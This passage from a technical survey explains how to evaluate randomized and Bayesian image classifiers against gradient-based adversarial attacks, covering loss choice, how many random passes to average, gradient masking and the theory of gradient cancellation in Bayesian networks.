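    or      L = −(log p_1 + ... + log p_K) / K     # mean of the losses
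    g = gradient of L with respect to x'
    x' = x' + α · sign(g)
    clip each pixel of x' to within ε of x and to the valid range
return x'
```

### How each target weights the passes

The gradient of the loss of the mean is $-\sum_s \nabla p_s / \sum_r p_r$. Since $\nabla p_s = p_s \nabla \log p_s$, it equals

$$\nabla L_{\text{loss of the mean}} = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{p_s}{\sum_r p_r}\, \nabla(-\log p_s)$$

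The mean of the losses gives every pass the weight $1/S$, while the loss of the mean prediction gives more weight to passes that still favour the true class and almost none to those the attack has already fooled.

Suppose that three passes in a two-class problem give the true class the probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. The averaged probability is 0.60, so the system answers correctly, and the loss of the mean is 0.51. The mean of the losses is 2.37, which would suggest a severe error. The answer changes when the loss of the mean rises above $\log 2$, about 0.69, but the mean of the losses has no such threshold.

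The equal weights actually favour the fooled pass, because the gradient of the cross-entropy is longer when the pass is wrong. With two classes, $\nabla(-\log p_s)$ is $1 - p_s$ times the gradient of that pass's margin loss. If the margin gradients all have the same length, the passes contribute to the attack in these proportions:

| | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.001 |
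| Share under the loss of the mean | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.6% |
| Share under the mean of the losses | 8.3% | 8.3% | 83.3% |

An attacker who follows the mean of the losses thus uses most of the budget on a pass that is already wrong. Lowering that pass's probability from 0.001 to 0.000001 would raise the mean of the losses to 4.68 but leave the averaged probability at 0.60. Lowering the other two probabilities to 0.7 would raise the mean of the losses only to 2.54, but it would change the system's answer because the averaged probability would fall to 0.47.

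By Jensen's inequality, the mean of the losses is never smaller than the loss of the mean prediction. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) uses this fact to justify training on noisy images, which minimises the mean of the losses. If that mean is low, the loss of the mean prediction must be low too. But an attacker who wants any wrong answer is trying to maximise the loss, and a high mean of the losses doesn't guarantee that the loss of the mean prediction is high.

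The 2017 attack did not have this problem because it minimised the loss for a particular wrong class. By the inequality, a low mean of the losses implies a high average probability for that class. This guarantee does not hold when an attack uses the same formula to push a model away from the true class.

*Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* (2020) proves that, in a large-data limit, the average of the loss gradients over the distribution of the network's weights vanishes. This average is the gradient of the mean loss. The gradient of the loss of the mean prediction can still be nonzero, because it weights each pass's loss gradient by the probability that pass gives the true class. If two passes have true-class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and loss gradients of $g$ and $-g$, the plain average is zero, but the weighted average is $0.29g$. If all passes give the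 true class the same probability, the two averages are equal and vanish together.

### Is the mean of the losses a weaker attack?

Feng and colleagues call averaging the gradients a weaker attack when the loss is convex, and advise evaluators to attack the loss of the averaged prediction. Part of this is true by definition for a system that averages its predictions. The input that maximises that loss gives the true class the lowest averaged probability possible within the budget, so no other objective can do better by that measure. This argument does not depend on convexity, which only determines which of the two losses is higher.

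However, PGD does not find the exact maximum, and with more than two classes, minimizing the true-class probability is not always the easiest way to cause an error. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the mean of the losses does worse in practice.

The clearest evidence comes from randomized smoothing. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attacked the softmax output averaged over noisy copies of the image, because the majority vote has no useful gradient. They compared the loss of this averaged output with the average of the losses on the individual copies, and labelled the solution for the latter "wrong". In support, they cited *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, whose attacks on the average of the losses had been ineffective. Their strongest attacks used the loss of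 the averaged output, and these also found good adversarial examples for the majority-vote classifier. Feng and colleagues' re-tests of Bayesian networks are less informative because they corrected other coding errors at the same time.

Averaging the losses is the weaker target, but it can still lower accuracy much more than an attack with one draw per step. *Comment on "Adv-BNN"* (Zimmermann, 2019) re-examined a Bayesian network trained on adversarial examples, which averaged 40 passes to classify each image. The original evaluation used a single new draw at each PGD step, whereas Zimmermann averaged the loss gradients over several draws. On STL-10, a set of small colour photographs, this reduced robust accuracy from 37.6% to 30.3% at $\varepsilon = 0.035$ and from 21.1% to 8.6% at $\varepsilon = 0.07$. An ordinary network with adversarial training had 30.6% and 10.8%, so the Bayesian network's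 apparent advantage disappeared. Zimmermann did not try the loss of the mean prediction, so 30.3% and 8.6% may still be too high.

Popovic and colleagues found something similar for a vision transformer, an image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of patches. They multiplied its internal features by random numbers and averaged over 50 passes. After adversarial training, this model classified 49.3% of ImageNet photographs correctly under PGD with one random draw per step at $\varepsilon = 2/255$. Averaging the loss gradients over five draws lowered its accuracy to 39.6%, below the 42.3% that the same transformer achieved without randomness.

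### Matching the target to the system

The advice to attack the loss of the mean prediction applies to systems that average their predictions. If a system answers from one random pass, the mean of the losses is the expected loss of its answer. Salman and colleagues describe maximising this quantity as finding an adversarial example of the underlying network that remains adversarial under the noise. The turtle photographs were a case of this kind, because the classifier classified each one separately.

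That makes the mean of the losses a natural choice for one-pass systems, though it can still rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose three equally likely passes give true-class probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.99 under one perturbation, and 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 under another. In a two-class problem, a one-pass system errs on two draws out of three under the first perturbation and on one out of three under the second, but the mean of the losses is only 0.54 for the first and 0.88 for the second. The loss of the mean also ranks the second higher, which is correct for an averaging system because only the second perturbation brings the average true-class probability below one half.

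Averaging the predictions and averaging the losses give the same result for a linear loss, such as Däubener and Fischer's margin over one fixed wrong class. The margin loss over all wrong classes is not linear, because the strongest wrong class may differ between passes. The attacker also has to compute the margin from the quantity that the system averages. In the earlier example, where the passes gave the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the true class's score minus the wrong class's score is 2.20, 2.20 and −6.91, which averages to −0.84. A system that averages scores, as in *Stochastic Security*, would give the true class a probability of 0.30 and answer wrongly, whereas a system that averages probabilities would still answer correctly.

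### The bias of the sampled loss of the mean

The attacker can only estimate the mean probability $\mu = \mathbb{E}_\theta[p]$ from $S$ draws. Call the estimate $\hat{p}$. It is correct on average, but its negative logarithm is too high on average. Expanding the logarithm around $\mu$ gives

$$-\log \hat{p} \approx -\log \mu - \frac{\hat{p} - \mu}{\mu} + \frac{(\hat{p}-\mu)^2}{2\mu^2}$$

The middle term averages to zero, and the expected value of $(\hat{p}-\mu)^2$ is $\text{Var}(p)/S$. The bias is therefore about

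$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \hat{p}\right] + \log \mu \approx \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{2S\mu^2}$$

If a random pass is equally likely to give 0.9, 0.9 or 0.001, the variance is 0.18 and the formula gives $0.25/S$. For ten draws this is 0.025, close to the exact value of 0.028. For a single draw the formula fails badly, because the spread is too wide for the expansion. The sampled loss of the mean is then the loss of one pass, and its expected value is the mean of the losses, 2.37. An evaluator who writes code for the loss of the mean but draws one mask per step is therefore attacking the mean of the losses. As the number of draws increases, the target moves toward the loss of the mean.

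The gradient estimate is also biased, as Salman and colleagues note, but it converges to the true gradient as the number of draws grows if the network is smooth. They found that the estimate worked very well in practice. Much of the bias has no effect on PGD, because the estimated gradient, $-\nabla\hat{p}/\hat{p}$, points in the same direction as $-\nabla\hat{p}$, and $\nabla\hat{p}$ is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla\mu$. Dividing by $\hat{p}$ changes only the gradient's length, which doesn't affect an attack that uses only the sign of each entry.

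### Ensembles too large to store

Some Bayesian methods produce hundreds or thousands of sampled networks, and a direct attack would have to hold all of them in memory to differentiate their average. Vadera, Shukla and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Adversarial Robustness of Monte Carlo and Distillation Methods*, avoided this by loading one network at a time, computing its loss gradient and adding it to a running total, so memory use stays constant however many networks there are. An attacker with the training data can also avoid storing the networks on disk by rerunning the sampler from one saved network and the random seed, which regenerates the others in order. This is slower, because each attack step needs a new run of the sampler.

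The attack that Vadera and colleagues describe is on the mean of the losses. They wrote that averaging the predictions makes the gradient of the ensemble's loss equal to the average of the members' loss gradients, but this does not hold for cross-entropy. Attacking the loss of the mean prediction needs hardly any more memory. The attacker keeps running totals of $p_s \nabla(-\log p_s)$ and $p_s$, and divides the first by the second after the last network. The result is a weighted average of the members' loss gradients, and it is exactly the gradient of the loss of the mean prediction.

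In 2020, Vadera and colleagues reported that the sampled ensembles had "excellent robustness". They tested FGSM and 40-step PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and both attacks succeeded much less often against the ensembles than against a single network. Robustness also increased with the number of sampled networks. But an attack on the mean of the losses can concentrate on networks that already misclassify the input, so its failures are weak evidence that an ensemble is robust.

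Later results do not support a general claim of this kind. In 2024, Feng and colleagues attacked the loss of the mean prediction on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the largest budget in the earlier tests. Robust accuracy was 0.57% for networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.10% for a single ordinary network of the same design. The sampling method and architecture differed from those used in 2020, so this was not a direct replication.

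## How many random passes an attack needs

A PGD attack that takes $T$ steps and averages $K$ random passes at each step computes $T \times K$ gradients. With a budget of 1,000 gradients, an evaluator can, for example, take 1,000 steps with one pass each or 100 steps with ten passes each. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) used $T \times K$ to compare attacks on systems that randomly transform the input before classifying it.

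The product measures running time only on hardware that is already fully loaded. The *Appendix* to that paper explains that an attacker with enough memory can run all $K$ passes of a step as one batch, but must run the steps one after another. Attacks on large systems can take prohibitively long either way. When Gao and colleagues tried to attack the purification system DiffPure, a single batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their graphics card.

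### Successive steps average too

In the linear dropout example, the gradient of a single pass has the right sign for every input the mask keeps and is zero for the rest. If each step of an $\ell_\infty$ attack draws a new mask, a pixel stays unchanged only if every mask drops it. The share of pixels that never move in $T$ steps is therefore $p^T$, which is 3% after five steps and 0.1% after ten when $p = 0.5$.

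A pixel also has to move often enough to reach the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$. With steps of $\varepsilon/4$, it has to be unmasked in four passes, and 99.9% of pixels reach the limit after 20 one-pass steps. If the attacker instead uses the 20 gradients for two steps of $\varepsilon/2$, with ten passes each, 99.8% of pixels reach it. How the attacker divides the gradients makes almost no difference in this example.

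Gao and colleagues found much the same on real networks. One of their test systems rotated each ImageNet photograph by a random angle of up to 90° in either direction. An attack with ten steps of five passes each fooled it on every image, and so did one with 50 steps of one pass each. They then repeated five published attacks that had used averaging, but with one pass per step.

| Defence | Published attack (steps × passes) | Success | One pass per step | Success |
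|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Discontinuous activation function | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for adversarial inputs | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The discontinuous activation function is deterministic. Its gradient is of little use to attackers, so they added noise to the input themselves.

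Three of the five one-pass attacks used smaller steps than the originals. The *Appendix* reports the same pattern for randomized smoothing, where one-pass attacks worked better with small steps and averaged attacks with large ones. Small steps barely change the image over many passes, so the gradients are all computed at nearly the same point, and adding them up is close to averaging them. An evaluator who turns averaging off but keeps the old step size may get a much weaker attack.

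### Fresh draws and fixed draws

Successive steps average over the randomness only if each one draws new random numbers. The resizing defence in the table, which Xie and colleagues published in 2018, has well over ten thousand possible patterns. It partly withstood an attack on a small fixed set of them but failed completely once the attack drew new patterns at every step. Averaging over several patterns within each step was not needed, since Gao and colleagues used only 200 steps with one new pattern each.

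With $M$ fixed patterns, the attacker optimizes the average loss over those patterns, and more steps only fit the perturbation to them more closely. In the linear example, a share $p^M$ of the pixels never changes, however long the attack runs. With three fixed masks and $p = 0.5$, that is one pixel in eight. If the attack draws new patterns at every step, the number of patterns it has used is $T \times K$, which grows with each step.

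This mistake is easy to make. If the evaluation code resets the random seed before every pass to make the results reproducible, every pass uses the same random pattern, even though the log records 30 samples per step.

### When the signs of single passes mislead

One-pass attacks can also fail with fresh draws. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to one pixel is the sum of contributions from three hidden units, $+5$, $-2$ and $-2$, and dropout removes each unit with probability 0.8. The mean derivative is positive, so the attacker should raise the pixel.

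A single pass gives a positive derivative only if the mask keeps the first unit, which has a probability of 0.2. The derivative is negative if the mask drops the first unit and keeps at least one of the others, which has a probability of $0.8 \times (1 - 0.8^2) = 0.288$. Otherwise it is zero. An attack that moves the pixel by the sign of each pass therefore lowers it by an average of 0.088 steps per pass, which is the wrong direction, and the pixel spends most of the attack near the wrong end of its budget. Smaller steps don't help, because the bias is the same at every step size.

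The sign discards the size of the derivative, so a rare $+5$ counts for no more than a common $-2$. Averaging several passes before taking the sign brings the sizes back in:

| Passes per step | Right direction | Wrong direction | No movement | Average movement per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 28.8% | 51.2% | −0.09 |
| 3 | 45.0% | 41.6% | 13.4% | +0.03 |
| 10 | 56.1% | 38.5% | 5.4% | +0.18 |
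| 100 | 80% | 19% | 1% | +0.62 |

If an attack can compute 1,000 gradients and there is no limit on how much the pixel can change, taking 1,000 steps with one random pass each moves the pixel an average of 88 steps in the wrong direction, while taking 100 steps with ten passes each moves it an average of 18 steps in the right direction. An attack that adds up the raw gradients instead of using their signs avoids this problem, because its expected step is proportional to the mean gradient.

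The failure depends on the amount of randomness. With a dropout rate of 0.5, the same three units give the right sign in 50% of passes and the wrong sign in 37.5%, so a one-pass attack moves in the right direction on average.

Gao and colleagues found a similar dependence when they varied a defence's randomness. Against a weak defence that added random noise to the image, a targeted attack (one that aims for a chosen wrong class) almost always succeeded with 100 gradients, whether it took 100 steps of one pass or ten steps of ten. Against randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.25 on pixel values between 0 and 1, one-pass attacks still did well if they ran long enough. At a standard deviation of 0.5, averaging was clearly better. With 1,000 gradients in total, 100 steps of ten passes succeeded on 40.3% of the images and 1,000 steps of one pass on 34.8%, each with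 its best step size. Misleading signs may account for part of this difference, but the experiment did not test for them.

### Getting more from each pass

In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022), Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner approached the problem as one of optimization with noisy gradients. For a smooth convex problem and a suitable step size, the error after $T$ steps is of the order

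$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. If $\sigma_1$ is the value for a single pass, averaging $K$ passes gives $\sigma = \sigma_1/\sqrt{K}$, and the second term becomes $\sigma_1/\sqrt{TK}$. It depends only on the total number of gradients, while the first term gets smaller with more steps. By this bound, one pass per step is the best use of a fixed budget. That agrees with the successful one-pass attacks above, but the bound assumes steps along the gradient itself, so it does not cover attacks that follow signs. The loss of a neural network is not convex either.

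The bound also suggests that reducing the variance of each pass helps an attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues did this for a defence that averages the softmax outputs for several copies of an image, each altered by a random series of transformations such as blurring, rotation and added noise. They tuned the transformations to make the defence as robust as they could, then changed the attack in three ways.

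They replaced the mean of the cross-entropy losses with the margin loss on the averaged scores, whose gradient estimates had the lowest variance of the losses they measured. In a residual network, each block adds its output to a copy of its input, so the gradient flows back through both the block and the copy. They halved the part that comes through the blocks, which made the gradients of different draws more similar. Momentum averages over recent steps by carrying part of each one into the next, but the best decay rate varied between settings, so they switched to AggMo, an optimizer that averages several momentum terms with different decay rates.

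They tested the attack on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at $\varepsilon = 16/255$. The defended network classified 89.0% of the unaltered images correctly. The usual EOT attack lowered this to 70.8%, and the new attack lowered it to 6.3%. With the new loss and backward pass but no momentum, accuracy was 51%, and with AggMo alone it was 23%. All of these attacks used ten passes per step, so the improvement did not come from extra samples.

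AggMo cannot correct the bias in the three-unit example, because the published algorithm takes the sign of each averaged gradient before adding it to the momentum. The attack still needs enough passes in each step to get most of the signs right.

The gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where the usual attack left 33.8% accuracy and the new one left 29.9%, so not every EOT result is off by 60 points. Even the new attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off, which makes it too slow for adversarial training. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained the defended network against a 50-step version, robust accuracy on Imagenette rose only to 8.7%, compared with 37.1% for an ordinary network with adversarial training.

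More passes don't help if the gradient is wrong on average, because averaging removes only the errors that vary between draws. An earlier version of this defence, BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms), includes transformations that have no useful gradient. Its designers trained a small network to imitate each transformation and backpropagated through the imitations, a technique called backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Sitawarin and colleagues found that these imitations were poor. With 40 steps, the attack left the model with 52.3% accuracy when it used the imitations for most of the transformations, and 25.2% when it used exact gradients wherever these existed.

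An attack can also waste its samples by stopping too soon. AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks for deterministic networks, normally stops attacking an image after the first misclassification, which in a random network may happen by chance. Its mode for random models, with 20 passes per step, left accuracy on Imagenette at 88.6%, almost the same as with no attack.

### Robustness and invariance

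The number of passes an attack needs depends on how much the network's randomness changes its output. Gao and colleagues call a classifier invariant if its answer is the same for every random transformation. An attacker could ignore the randomness of a perfectly invariant classifier, and extra passes would not help. Operators still want invariance, because without it the random transformations cause errors on ordinary inputs. They usually get it by training the network on transformed images.

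Gao and colleagues proved that this creates a trade-off in a simple model. Each input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $-1$ for one class and $+1$ for the other. The attacker may shift the input by 1, and the defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The first two columns of figures come from the paper and its appendix, and the last column is their product.

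| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Share of correct answers that survive the attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, threshold unchanged | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Random shift, threshold adjusted | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Adjusted threshold, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Gao and colleagues measured robustness by the middle column. This measure rises when the random shift makes the classifier less accurate, falls when the classifier adapts, and returns to its original value when a majority vote removes the remaining variation. The last column, however, shows that the defence never increases the number of inputs classified correctly under attack. The random classifiers tie exactly with the undefended one only at a budget of 1. They do worse with a smaller budget and better with a larger one.

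Their experiments showed the same pattern. They ran a targeted attack with 20 passes per step on a CIFAR-10 network with added noise of standard deviation 0.25. Before the network was trained on noisy images, the attack succeeded on only 1.1% of inputs, but the network's accuracy was 14.7%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Training on noisy images raised its accuracy to 77.9% and the attack's success rate to 29.5%. With up to six BaRT transformations on Imagenette, training brought accuracy back above 90%, and the attack then succeeded almost every time with only one pass per step.

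The proof covers only the simple model, and a network that hardly works is a poor baseline for robustness, so the retrained networks are more informative. Increasing their noise from 0.12 to 1.0 reduced the targeted attack's success rate from 63.1% to 12.3%, but also reduced accuracy without an attack from 83.6% to 56.7%.

### What recent evaluations used

DRIFT, a defence from 2025, passes each image through a small filter chosen at random from a set of four. The filters are trained to have gradients that point in different directions. *DRIFT* includes a test of how the number of samples affects a PGD attack on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet:

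| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 5 passes per step | 10 passes | 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 82.0% | 77.2% | 76.1% |
| 2/255 | 74.6% | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| 4/255 | 57.6% | 44.4% | 38.6% |
| 8/255 | 37.5% | 24.8% | 18.5% |

Increasing the number of passes from 5 to 20 lowered robust accuracy by 6 points at the smallest budget and by 19 at the two largest. Accuracy came close to levelling off only in the first row. The paper's main comparison reports a robust accuracy of 56.7% for this network at 4/255, which is close to the five-pass figure and 18 points above the twenty-pass figure of 38.6%. Even the twenty-pass figure is only an upper limit, because accuracy was still falling at 20 passes.

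If the choice among four filters is the only randomness, the attacker doesn't need to sample. Running all four filters at every step gives the exact mean gradient and takes one fewer pass than the attack with the fewest passes in the table. The test did not include this four-filter attack.

Some evaluations use no random passes. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026) proposed a detector for inputs unlike the training data in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*. It computes a score for 25 noisy copies of the image and combines the median score with a measure of the spread. For their main robustness results, they used 40 steps of PGD on the underlying score, without the noise or the median. At $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, an attack that raises the score reduced one standard detector's AUROC to 3.5%. (AUROC is the chance that the detector ranks a random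 familiar input above a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%.) With the new method added to that detector, the AUROC was 54.3%.

The second figure is barely better than guessing, and it comes from an attack that left out most of the defence. Adding random passes would also take some care, because averaging the gradients over noisy copies raises the mean score, but this detector uses the median, which depends only on the middle-ranked copy.

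### Telling whether the samples were enough

The number of passes an attack needs depends on the system. One per step was enough to break the resizing defence, while 20 were too few for DRIFT. The most direct check is to double the passes per step until robust accuracy stops falling, then do the same with the number of steps. The step size needs retuning each time, since averaged gradients allow larger steps. An evaluator with limited compute can also keep the total number of passes fixed and compare different ways of dividing it among steps, as Gao and colleagues did. If many one-pass steps do as well as fewer averaged ones, the noise in each step probably isn't limiting the attack.

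Comparing gradients directly takes less computation. The evaluator computes two averages of $K$ passes at the same point, with separate draws, and measures the cosine $c$ between them. In a network with many inputs, the noise in the two averages is nearly orthogonal, so the cosine of each average with the true mean gradient is about $\sqrt{c}$. If two ten-pass averages have a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of about 0.71 with the true mean, and by the formula for the linear example, reaching 0.95 would take about 93 passes. For an attack that uses signs, the evaluator should also count the pixels on which the two averages have opposite signs. Repeating the measurement at several points along the attack is also worthwhile, because the gradients may scatter more near the decision boundary than at the original image.

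An attack can pass both checks and still be weak for other reasons. The cosine may be close to 1 even though every pass backpropagates through the same bad approximation, and accuracy may stop falling because the loss or the optimizer is poor. A flat curve is more convincing if a second attack, using momentum and a different loss, levels off at the same accuracy.

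## Gradient masking and real robustness in dropout and Bayesian networks

A model masks its gradients if they are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. PGD then fails to find those examples, so accuracy under PGD overstates the model's robustness. The term *gradient masking* covers any cause, including training that happens to produce gradients pointing the wrong way. Athalye and colleagues introduced the narrower term *obfuscated gradients* for defences whose design makes the gradients useless. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

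Obfuscated gradients come in three kinds. *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong because a step of the defence has no derivative or because rounding errors corrupt the calculation. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. A slight change in the colour usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. *Stochastic gradients* vary from one random draw to the next, as in Monte Carlo dropout. *Vanishing or exploding gradients* are typical of defences that run a network many times, feeding each output back in as the next input. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives of all the rounds, so if each round contributes a factor of 0.5, fifty rounds shrink the gradient to about $10^{-15}$ of its size, and a factor of 1.5 enlarges it more than 600 million times.

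Averaging over random passes cures only stochastic gradients, and a random network can have the other faults as well.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest masked gradients:

1. A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
2. A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
3. An attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some inputs.
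4. Random search within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
5. A much larger budget does not raise the success rate.

None of these could happen if the gradient attack found the worst perturbation available. For example, a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, and an attacker with no limit on the perturbation size can replace the image with a picture of something else.

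Thermometer encoding showed the second sign. Its designers reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ for a network they also trained on adversarial examples. But adversarial examples made for a different network, without using the defended network's gradients, lowered the defended network's accuracy to 67%. When Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of the encoding in the backward pass, accuracy fell to 30%.

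### Stochastic activation pruning

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP), the relative of dropout in which a unit's chance of survival depends on its activation, combined noisy gradients with a numerical fault. In a layer with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, the defence draws $r$ units with replacement, choosing unit $j$ with probability $p_j = |h_j| / \sum_k |h_k|$. A unit stays on if it comes up at least once:

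$$\tilde{h}_j = \begin{cases} \dfrac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r} & \text{if unit } j \text{ comes up} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The divisor is the unit's probability of survival, so its expected output stays the same. Strong units nearly always survive, and most of the weak ones drop out. (Athalye and colleagues describe the preference the other way round, with strong units more likely to drop out.)

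The original evaluation of SAP used only one-step attacks. A single step can do a lot of damage to a deterministic network, but on a random one it uses the whole perturbation budget on the gradient of one draw, and no later step corrects the direction. A one-step test also can't reveal the first warning sign, because there is no iterative attack to compare it with.

The numerical fault came from division by numbers very close to zero, which made the gradients explode in the backward pass. The formula's rescaling step is a likely place for this division. If $p_j$ is $10^{-8}$, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $1-p_j$ to exactly 1, so the computed probability of survival is 0 and the division gives an infinite or undefined value. Backpropagation can then spread this value to every pixel.

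With the fault repaired and ten gradients averaged at each step, the attack reduced accuracy to 9% at $\varepsilon = 0.015$ and 0% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. Athalye and colleagues also tried a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten draws. Accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.031$ was still below 10%, so the perturbations did not depend on lucky draws.

Gao and colleagues later broke SAP with one pass per step, so averaging within a step was not essential. The attack needed many steps and a working backward pass.

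### Why a random defence can pass the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their five signs might not characterize every case of masking, but later papers often treated the absence of all five as proof that a defence did not depend on it. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) gave parametric noise injection (PNI) as a counterexample. PNI combines adversarial training with Gaussian noise added to a network's weights or layer outputs, and adjusts the noise's strength during training. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

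Popovic and colleagues adversarially trained image classifiers with and without PNI and attacked them with ten-step PGD. At each step, the attack used either the loss gradient from one random draw or the average gradient over several draws. They averaged over 25 draws for the ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on 100 ImageNet classes, and five for DeiT-S, a vision transformer trained on all 1,000. The figures below are for weight noise with one strength per layer.

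| Network and budget | No noise | Noise, one draw per step | Noise, averaged draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4% | 70.3% | 62.7% |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3% | 44.8% | 40.6% |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise seemed to improve robustness by as much as ten points, but it lowered robustness by one to six points when the attack averaged gradients. All the other noise placements the group tried gave the same pattern. On DeiT-S, averaging alone did not reveal the weakness, and the noisy network still scored slightly higher than the plain one under a one-step attack with averaged gradients.

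Popovic and colleagues relied on the designers' report that PNI passes the checklist and did not run the five tests on their own networks, so this part of the counterexample is second-hand. Even so, a noisy gradient should pass. For an image with 3,072 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true gradient. A gradient estimate with a cosine of 0.3 is far better, so the attack beats random search. It also improves with more steps and a larger budget, and it succeeds on every image if the budget is unlimited. But each step makes only 30% of the progress that the true gradient would allow.

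The checklist mostly compares the attack with weaker attacks, so it detects gradients that are almost useless. An evaluator needs a stronger attack to find out whether a usable gradient still makes the attack less successful than it could be. Popovic and colleagues recommended adding EOT to the test, but warned that this might not cover every case either.

### The argument that Bayesian gradients cancel out

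Averaging recovers a useful gradient for SAP and PNI, but according to one line of theory, it removes the gradient in Bayesian networks. *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks* argued in 2020 that the average loss gradient of a very wide, fully trained Bayesian network is zero. The argument starts from the observation that most combinations of 784 pixel values look like static, while images of digits occupy a thin surface, called a manifold, within the space of all combinations.

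Averaging over sampled networks can cancel their gradients. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. The data then contain no information about the weights attached to it. If these weights are independent of the others under the prior (the distribution before training), they keep their prior distribution, which is symmetric about zero. When the pixel lights up, some sampled networks raise the score for "3", and others lower it equally often and by as much. Each network has a nonzero gradient for this pixel, but in this special case the mean gradient is exactly zero for a network of any width.

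The 2020 argument extends the idea to every direction that leads away from the data:

1. The data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space.
2. The network is so wide, and the training data so plentiful, that training brings the loss to zero everywhere on the surface.
3. Moving along the surface therefore does not change the loss, so the gradient at a data point can only be perpendicular to the surface.
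4. For every network with a perpendicular gradient $v$, there is another with the same architecture that gives the same outputs on the surface but has the gradient $-v$.
5. The prior favours neither network and both fit the data equally well, so both are equally probable after training.
6. The gradients cancel in the average, and an attack that follows the average loss gradient has no direction to take.

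The pairing in the fourth and fifth steps leaves a gap in the proof, because even if each network has an opposite, the networks with gradient $v$ might have more total probability than those with gradient $-v$. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues pointed this out themselves in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), where they described the earlier result as a basis for conjecture and gave a different proof.

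The new proof uses the fact that a Bayesian network with independent Gaussian priors approaches a Gaussian process as its width grows. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, defined by a kernel $K(x,x')$ that specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. After training on $N$ points, the mean prediction for a regression problem is a weighted sum

$$m(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, K(x, x_i)$$

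in which the weights $c_i$ do not depend on $x$. Take a kernel of the form $K(x,x') = g(x \cdot x')$, and let $v$ be a direction perpendicular to the data surface. The slope of the mean prediction in that direction is

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial v} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\, g'(x \cdot x_i)\,(v \cdot x_i) = 0$$

The proof assumes that the surface is a flat subspace through the origin, so $v$ is perpendicular to every training point and every term is zero. The result does not depend on the number of training points. Bortolussi and colleagues extended it to two-class problems and to the kernels of common architectures. The slope along the surface is generally not zero, because a network that fits the data follows the true function there.

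They checked the prediction on data from a line in a two-dimensional plane. Bayesian networks with 512 hidden units, sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, had an average slope perpendicular to the line of between 0.013 and 0.048, depending on the noise assumed in the data. An ordinary network of the same design had a slope of 0.123.

### What the theorem leaves open

Real image classifiers violate the premises. They have finite width, their posterior distributions (the distributions of the weights after training) are approximate, and there is no reason to expect the surface of natural images to be flat. Bortolussi and colleagues expect approximate cancellation on curved surfaces if only nearby training points influence a prediction. They may be right, but the 2020 paper acknowledges that there is no rigorous way to tell how close a given network is to the limit. Even being close may not protect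 a network, because FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each derivative. A gradient that shrinks a thousandfold without changing sign gives exactly the same attack.

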